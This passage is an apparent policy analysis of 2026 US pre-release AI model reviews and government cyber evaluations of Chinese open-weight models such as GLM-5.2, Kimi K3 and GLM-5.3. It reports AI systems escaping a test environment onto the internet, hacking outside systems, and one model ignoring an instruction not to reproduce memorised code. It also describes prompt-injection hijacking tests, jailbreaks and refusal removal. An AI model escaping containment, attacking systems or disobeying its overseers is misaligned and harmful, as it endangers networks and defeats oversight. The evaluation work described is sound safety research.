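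The government helps the developer choose the partners, whose role is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. In the order, President Trump also told officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is therefore meant partly to give defenders a head start, and partly to let the government learn what a model can do.

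The order rules out mandatory licensing only under Section 3, so it does not stop an agency from using another law to hold back a model, as the Department of Commerce did within weeks.

### Export controls and a delayed release

In mid-June BIS sent Anthropic an export control directive that forced the company to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, described this as part of a rapid tightening of American policy. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

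高 reported that at the end of June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner's access individually. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it that month.

Officials could hardly have intervened in this way with an open-weight model. The directive to Anthropic seems to have gone beyond BIS's 2025 export rule, which put no new restrictions on customers who used a model through an API. Five Democratic senators questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic and asked the White House what criteria it used to evaluate models. They wanted Congress to replace changing ad hoc instructions with public rules.

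### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework was finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but the White House did not plan to publish it. The order did not require the White House to withhold it, since it classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework. Outsiders' knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings.

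They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. This definition could be wider than the order's cyber threshold, since biological and chemical weapons are also national security risks. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it, and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would do the review.

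Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release rather than early versions. A late test measures nearly the same product that customers will get, but it leaves less time to act on a bad result. It also misses what a company does with a model before submitting it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July relied partly on an unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI researchers traced the incident back to early May, according to Nolan. A review timed to the release date would probably have come too late. The limits on employees' access would help only during the review.

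It is not clear which companies have joined, and there appears to be no public list of participants. Nolan wrote that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini, writing that day, could not establish whether the framework was final, and Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details until then. A company that has agreed in general may still not submit a particular model when a competitor is about to release one.

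In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. On 29 September President Trump instead announced a second voluntary agreement, which he signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to examine the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these steps gives government testers new access to models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

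CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, was losing some of its independence. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. If that continues, the government may learn more about American models but tell the public less.

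### Open-weight models and the difference in timing

President Trump's order does not mention open-weight models. It defines covered models by their cyber ability, so a sufficiently capable open-weight model would qualify. The exemption for open-weight models comes from the framework, which Axios reported also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

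The exemption is awkward to apply because every open-weight model is closed until its developer publishes the weights. Whether officials review a new model must therefore depend on what the developer plans to do with it. The reported terms don't cover a company that announces an open release and then changes its mind, or one that sells access first and publishes the weights months later.

American open-weight developers may not gain much from being exempt. They avoid a delay, which helps them catch up with the leaders, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

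Chinese developers normally don't give CAISI access to their models before release. CAISI published its evaluation of V4 eight days after the model's release, which is quick, but by then anyone could have copied the weights. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, a much smaller step than agreeing to share unreleased models.

Open weights make up for some of this disadvantage when CAISI measures what a model can do. CAISI can download a Chinese model and remove its refusals, which gives it the kind of version that American developers supply under their agreements. A Chinese model available only through an API is harder to test, because CAISI has to work around the safeguards and send its test questions to the developer.

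The difference in timing also affects estimates of how far China lags. CAISI's chart uses release dates, but its staff may already have tested a stronger, unreleased American model. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, a Chinese model that matches it in November is eight months behind the American model's release and ten months behind its completion. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but CAISI usually can't test them, so officials could easily overestimate the American lead.

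NTIA's plan for early warning still depends on early access. Testing a closed model 30 days before release gives officials an extra month to prepare before an open-weight model catches up. In May, CAISI estimated the gap between a closed model's release and an open-weight equivalent at eight months, so officials would have about nine months if the American developer agrees to the test.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

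The main argument for mandatory testing is that a company can refuse a voluntary test when the results matter most, such as when it is racing a competitor or already suspects a problem. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If a company's own staff can't get it to delay a release, outside testers it has invited are unlikely to do better. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and would let the government block the release of high-risk models, 高 reported.

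Supporters of a voluntary system argue that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies also need room to innovate in safety. A voluntary system might also give the government more access. Developers now give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards and help its staff test them, while a company complying unwillingly with a law might hand over only what the law specified.

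The administration may also have had little choice. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argued that the review is voluntary because no statute yet authorises a mandatory one. A mandatory review would also be hard to combine with a secret threshold, since companies would need to know what the law required of them.

But the events of June make it doubtful that the present system is really voluntary. Jessica Ji of CSET told 高 that companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar point to Nolan's readers from the other side of the argument. He called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" that might prove more arbitrary than President Biden's rules. Both criticisms are reasons to publish criteria, which a law could require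 even if testing stayed optional. A law could also give companies a way to appeal, which they lack when officials make a private request.

State laws require disclosure rather than testing. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours.

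In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put federal oversight under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, objects to leaving the work to the national security agencies, where the public can't question it. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, wants the new Congress to set safety standards once Democrats take the majority in January, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Congress could also make review a condition of government sales or export approval, a possibility SecureWorld raised. A developer could still refuse a test, but would lose federal customers or foreign sales.

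## June and July 2026: testing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows in detail how the office tests a model it can download. The Beijing company Z.ai released the model with its weights on 16 June 2026. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. A month after GLM-5.2 came out, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish the weights later. Officials who wanted to know quickly what K3 could do had to test it without the weights.

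### Running a downloaded model

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API or another company's hosted copy. It warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A hosting company can add filters or instructions, or change the model without telling anyone, so using the downloaded files let CAISI know exactly which model it was testing.

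GLM-5.2 comes in a version that stores each weight in 16 bits and a compressed version that uses 8. The compressed version needs about half the memory but rounds the weights more coarsely, which can make a model slightly worse. CAISI tested the compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve it to users. CAISI also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including the maximum amount of reasoning.

To rule out errors in its set-up, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It had done the same check with GPQA-Diamond for V4. Much lower scores would have suggested a mistake or damage from the compression, although neither test involves work as an agent. On the mathematics contests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the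 difference between most leading models on those contests.

CAISI also limited how much work a model could do on each task. It allowed one million weighted tokens for each hacking exercise and each PortBench program, and 500,000 for each repair in SWE-bench Verified. On ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark new to the set, a model could send up to 300 messages per task. A model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it would have succeeded with more, so the scores measure what it can do with a fixed amount of computing.

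### Testing with and without filters

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the separate filters their developers add, which it calls system-level safeguards, because a blocked request would have counted as a failure. For the hijacking and misuse tests, it used the American models with filters, as the public gets them. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 in any test, to match what someone would get by downloading the weights.

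The capability scores are therefore useful for comparing what each country's developers can build, but they overstate how much hacking help an ordinary customer can get from an American model. In *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies K3's weights, Moonshot AI reports running public versions of American models on its own programming benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back on 13 others, apparently to a less capable model. An attacker might therefore prefer a weaker model that never refuses.

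CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. It did not test an abliterated version of GLM-5.2, meaning one whose weights had been altered to remove the refusals. The refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, since the model refused none of the benchmark's ten tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. If refusals lowered the American models' scores, their real lead is a little larger than the published one.

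The misuse tests are limited in a different way, because they compare GLM-5.2 without filters to American models with their filters. The results show what users of each will encounter, but not which developer trained its model better.

### What GLM-5.2 could do

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench to measure how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. ExploitBench measures its progress with 16 milestones. Early ones include reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash, and later ones include reading and writing arbitrary parts of V8's memory and controlling which instructions it runs next. The last is arbitrary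 code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The score is the percentage of available milestones the model reaches across all tasks. The model receives the patch, so its task resembles that of a criminal who studies a security update and then attacks people who haven't installed it. ExploitBench therefore doesn't test whether the model can discover a flaw.

The table gives CAISI's results in per cent. It includes DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the previous leader among the Chinese models CAISI had tested.

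| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (held out) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
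| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated the model's overall capability close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In May, CAISI had matched V4 to GPT-5, a model eight months older, so the Chinese developers seem to have narrowed the gap by two months.

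The scores give reason to doubt this. GLM-5.2 and V4 are within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks both took, and V4 is ahead on two of those. GLM-5.2 is clearly better only on the hacking exercises. Some of the apparent gain probably comes from CAISI's decision to drop ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest tests, but the published figures don't show how much.

Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did, placing its coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use similar numbers of tokens. On PortBench, a secret benchmark that developers can't have trained on, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6, which had solved 60% in May. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, so PortBench's secrecy can't explain the whole disagreement.

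GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in cybersecurity. This time CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber, using the same statistical method as for the overall score. It placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a gap of four months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports the finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6. The institute gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the hardest suited specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost less than half as much ($6.12 per task against $15.17). In a long simulated attack on a network, however, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated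 open-weight models slightly, since it had made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating cyber incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. These results are more favorable than CAISI's but need not contradict them, because a model may be good at spotting a flaw in code or tracing an intruder through records and still be unable to build the attack that ExploitBench requires. The firms' tests would be more useful to a company choosing a model to defend its systems.

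### Hijacking and refusals

In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's agents far easier to hijack than American ones, using attacks it had not adapted to each model. For GLM-5.2 it used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent handles simulated e-mails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four harmful tasks and three places to hide the instructions. It picked the best attack for each model on one set of examples, then measured that attack's success rate on another. None of the attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

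CAISI then used an automated system that invents attacks, tries them and improves them for the model being tested. The system needed more rounds to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed-weight ones. This is a fairer test than a fixed list of attacks, but CAISI ran it with only one harmful task and one place to hide the attack. Its conclusion that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more resistant than other open-weight models seems about right.

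Whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended on how openly the request stated its purpose. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, such as requests for help with sabotage or evading defences. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal might have gained little. But the model worked on all ten ExploitBench tasks without refusing, even though they involved building attacks on a real browser component.

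One explanation is that the ExploitBench tasks look like ordinary security research. Professionals build such attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model can't easily distinguish their requests from a criminal's. A criminal could therefore get help from GLM-5.2 without a jailbreak by leaving out the criminal purpose.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not measure how much someone planning a poisoning could learn. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described a harsher evaluation of the same model, which placed it a few months behind American models on capability but far behind on safety.

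### Kimi K3 arrives without its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI had completed on 8 July. By then K3 was getting most of the attention. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that, in blind comparisons run by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, the programming of what users see in a website or app. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, called the coding result "concerning" and used it to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

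Moonshot AI also reported strong scores for K3. On FrontierSWE, a software engineering benchmark, K3 scored 81.2, between GPT-5.6 Sol's 71.3 and Fable 5's 86.6. On SWE-Marathon, K3 scored 42, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 39 and Fable 5's 35. But Fable 5 fell back in 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, and Moonshot acknowledged that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Unlike CAISI, Moonshot could test American models only with their safeguards on.

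CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of K3's cyber ability on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. CAISI had taken three weeks to finish its work on GLM-5.2 and another nine days to publish it. The K3 assessment was faster partly because it covered much less. NIST said that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited the testers to a selection of cyber evaluations. It did not say who was hosting the model, but since the weights were not yet public, the testers presumably used a service run by Moonshot or one of its partners.

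Indecision within the government, as well as technical difficulty, can delay such results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then held the results for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. In the same article, the official called K3 the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from UK AISI.

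### Exploits and a simulated network

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the most cyber-capable American models, which NIST did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 could often make progress towards an attack but could not complete one. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the American leaders did so in 20 on average. K3's failure on all 41 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would have had about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

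The joint assessment's 24% for GLM-5.2 is higher than the 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2, which used the same benchmark, and the gap is larger than that report's margin of 0.9 points. Neither report explains the difference, so K3's 32% is safest to compare with the other scores in the joint assessment. Comparing it with the earlier report's 38.1% for Opus 4.8 would suggest that K3 had nearly caught up with that model, which may not be true.

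The testers also gave K3 a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines divided among four subnetworks. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. The attacker starts with access to the network and must explore it, break into web applications, steal login details and move from machine to machine. The attacker must then compromise the system that builds the company's software and, in the last step, steal data. TechInformed noted that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

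K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached 11, and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it access and told it to. But the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route for the attacker to follow, so a company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

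Ten attempts are also too few to measure precisely how often K3 would succeed. With one success in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best American models had completed the network in six and seven of ten attempts, so they are probably much more reliable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

NIST warned that K3's overall cyber score was less certain than those of other models because it came from ExploitBench alone. The other models had attempted more tasks, in several areas of hacking. K3's wider margin of error accounts for bad luck on the 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is worse at attacking V8 than at other kinds of hacking. That may be the case, since K3 closed about 15% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on ExploitBench, but about a third of it on the network. The network figure overstates K3's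 progress, however, if the remaining steps are the hardest.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. If the testers used a service run by Moonshot, neither the model's training nor any filters around it stopped it. Users who later ran the weights themselves would have faced no stronger safeguards.

UK AISI planned to give K3 its usual set of cyber tests once the weights were public. NIST updated the joint assessment on 12 August, two weeks after the weights came out, but the page still listed their release as due by 27 July, and K3's overall score was still based only on ExploitBench.

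### When K3 became open

For its first 11 days, K3 was a closed-weight model that Moonshot had promised to open, but many people already called it open. On 18 July the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described it as the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters, at 2.8 trillion. Less than two days before the planned release, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) still showed a countdown to 27 July and no weights. An official who recorded K3 as open at its launch would have been wrong. Until the release, Moonshot could still have changed the model, refused a customer or cancelled the release.

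The model card confirms that Moonshot published the full weights but gives no date. It cites scores as of 23 July, so Moonshot must have finished this version of the card after the launch. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a post on Willison's technology blog (Willison, 2026), dates the release to 27 July and gives the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) and *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026) give the same date. By the time Willison wrote his post, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own prices.

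Lv called K3 open-source and wrote that Moonshot had released it under a modified MIT licence, but the model card names a "Kimi K3 License" for both the code and the weights. Willison explained that an earlier Moonshot model, K2, had used a modified MIT licence, which added only a requirement that very large businesses display the model's name. The K3 licence is more restrictive and is no longer presented as a version of MIT. Willison gave Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials.

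Moonshot AI posted a licence with K3's weights that lets most people use, change, share and sell the model without paying a fee. The main restriction is on companies that sell access to language models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue from all sources above $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The blog Interconnected called the limit "comically low" and observed that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

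A separate clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both conditions. A large bank could therefore run K3 for its own staff without permission, while a cloud company of the same size would have to negotiate with Moonshot before selling access to it. Because some users need permission, K3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, regardless of what else Moonshot publishes.

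These terms affect who can profit from K3 and give Moonshot some influence over the large companies that host it.

### How the Commerce Department presented the result

The Commerce Department published the K3 assessment through NIST, which led with the finding that K3 "performs significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models". The evidence supports this well. K3 was far behind on both tests, and its failure to achieve code execution in 41 tasks is hard to explain in any other way.

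The finding shows that K3 was behind, but not by how many months, because NIST compared it with the newest leading American models and did not name an older one of about the same ability. CAISI had named one for GLM-5.2. The American average of 76.2% on ExploitBench was also far above the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, the best American model on that test in the GLM-5.2 report. Newer models probably explain much of the increase, though a change in the test set-up could also have raised the scores.

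The testers did not examine K3's general ability or its front-end coding, which had worried Sacks, but some readers took the assessment as an answer to the wider excitement about K3. Shen wrote that it challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in the interview with Froman, contrasted it with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models, which was a claim about general ability. The published results roughly suggest that K3 is close to the American models at office work and building websites but well behind at hacking.

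For officials worried about misuse, comparing K3 with other open models matters more than comparing it with the leading American models, whose developers can still block an attacker. NTIA's test of marginal risk would compare K3 with the open models already available. K3 was clearly more capable at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking only a month earlier. NIST reported this directly after its headline finding.

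Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, focused on the safeguards in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August. He quoted the finding that they had not prevented K3 from attempting cyberattacks. He added that K3 had since escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models. CAISI had no permanent director at the time, because Chris Fall had resigned in July after three months in the job.

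Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had directed it to study them. Both of CAISI's 2025 evaluations of Chinese models included such tests, but its reports on GLM-5.2 and K3 contain none.

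## August to December 2026: GLM-5.3 and how far behind open models are

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 14 August 2026. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings.

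The weights must have come out on or very near 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) confirms both the two-week delay and a release in August. Z.ai used the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone may therefore use, change and sell the model, and cloud companies don't need a separate agreement like the one Moonshot requires for K3.

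OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their best hacking models for longer than Z.ai did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that both make organisations register before using them, whereas Z.ai's precautions were temporary. The fortnight before the weights came out also gave defenders little time to fix flaws. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Even if Z.ai told every project at once, many could not have written, tested and distributed repairs in that time.

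The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a model on particular kinds of work after it has learned from a huge body of text. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during this stage. Officials had little chance of predicting the jump, since Z.ai had not expected it and announced the model only 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

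### What outside testers found

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws. SC Media reported that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Four organisations outside the company then published their own results.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. AsiaOne reported that CAISI estimated GLM-5.3 was around four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI also gave it about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 component into working attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

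GLM-5.3 scored 61%, compared with 32% for K3 in July and the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI counted GLM-5.3's best of three attempts at each task, which raises a score. It may not have done so in July, in which case the comparison favors GLM-5.3.

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran the same 41 tasks with one attempt at each and published its results on 30 October. The benchmark's scoring software runs each attack the model submits and records which of five stages it reaches. The table gives the institute's results as 日本時事新聞 reported them.

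| ExploitBench, one attempt per task | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 16 | 8.34 | 3.37 | 5.22 |
| Tasks in which the model reached the most advanced stage | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks in which it reached at least the middle stage | 31 | 5 | 19 |

GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of the eight most advanced cases. In July, K3 had not achieved it in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models had achieved it in 20 on average. Even with a single attempt per task, GLM-5.3 was far ahead of earlier open-weight models but well short of the best closed ones.

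The institute warned against overinterpreting the results. It tested V8 by itself, but an attacker would also have to defeat the other protections in a real browser. The flaws were also already known, so the model may have seen published analyses of them during training. The results can't show whether GLM-5.3 worked out its attacks or partly remembered them.

Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code partly by remembering the original, which makes alterations much easier to spot. Irregular planted flaws in the code and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it doesn't necessarily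 distort comparisons between countries. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so.

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share a base model, so memory from the original training can't explain much of the improvement, though Z.ai might have included similar material in post-training. A remembered attack works as well as a new one against computers that lack the latest security updates, but knowing if the model relied on memory matters a great deal for predicting whether it can exploit flaws that nobody has published.

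Irregular's main test contained 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with several stages that depend on one another. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* described how the older model often got through the early stages but failed to carry its progress through the rest. Closed models were still much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, AsiaOne reported, although the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

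Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and has publicly supported mandatory testing, published its analysis on 29 September. It therefore had an interest in finding GLM-5.3 both capable and badly protected. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's Mythos. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They acknowledged that defenders could use the model's abilities too.

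The capability finding is easier to trust because other testers got similar results. GLM-5.3 scored 61% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test and 52% in the Japanese institute's, compared with the 57.2% that CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview. Irregular's tests support the finding on safeguards, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have checked the comparison with Claude. That comparison matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through a hosted service, since people who download the model can remove the refusals.

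All four testers found a large advance. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building a single attack from a known flaw, but much further behind the newest American models at carrying out a long attack from beginning to end.

### How UK AISI measures the lag

The UK's AI Security Institute had been measuring the same gap by a simpler method than CAISI's. It finds the closed model with results closest to the open-weight model's, then counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, UK AISI put the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. In its unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

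Both ends of the July range came from GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on the simulated network called The Last Ones. UK AISI used 70 of its 96 short tasks because it could compare results on those with results for older models. Only eight of the 70 were at the expert level, so a model's result on the hardest tasks depends on a very small sample.

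The headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the other open-weight model in the study. V4 matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, a lag of five months. In long attacks on the simulated network, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Its lag there was more than seven months, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4 and had not been among the best cyber models even when new. UK AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few such networks and couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

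Like NTIA, UK AISI values the lag because it gives time to prepare. It warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model was the first open-weight one to equal Anthropic's Mythos 5, which UK AISI treated as representative of the best closed models of June 2026.

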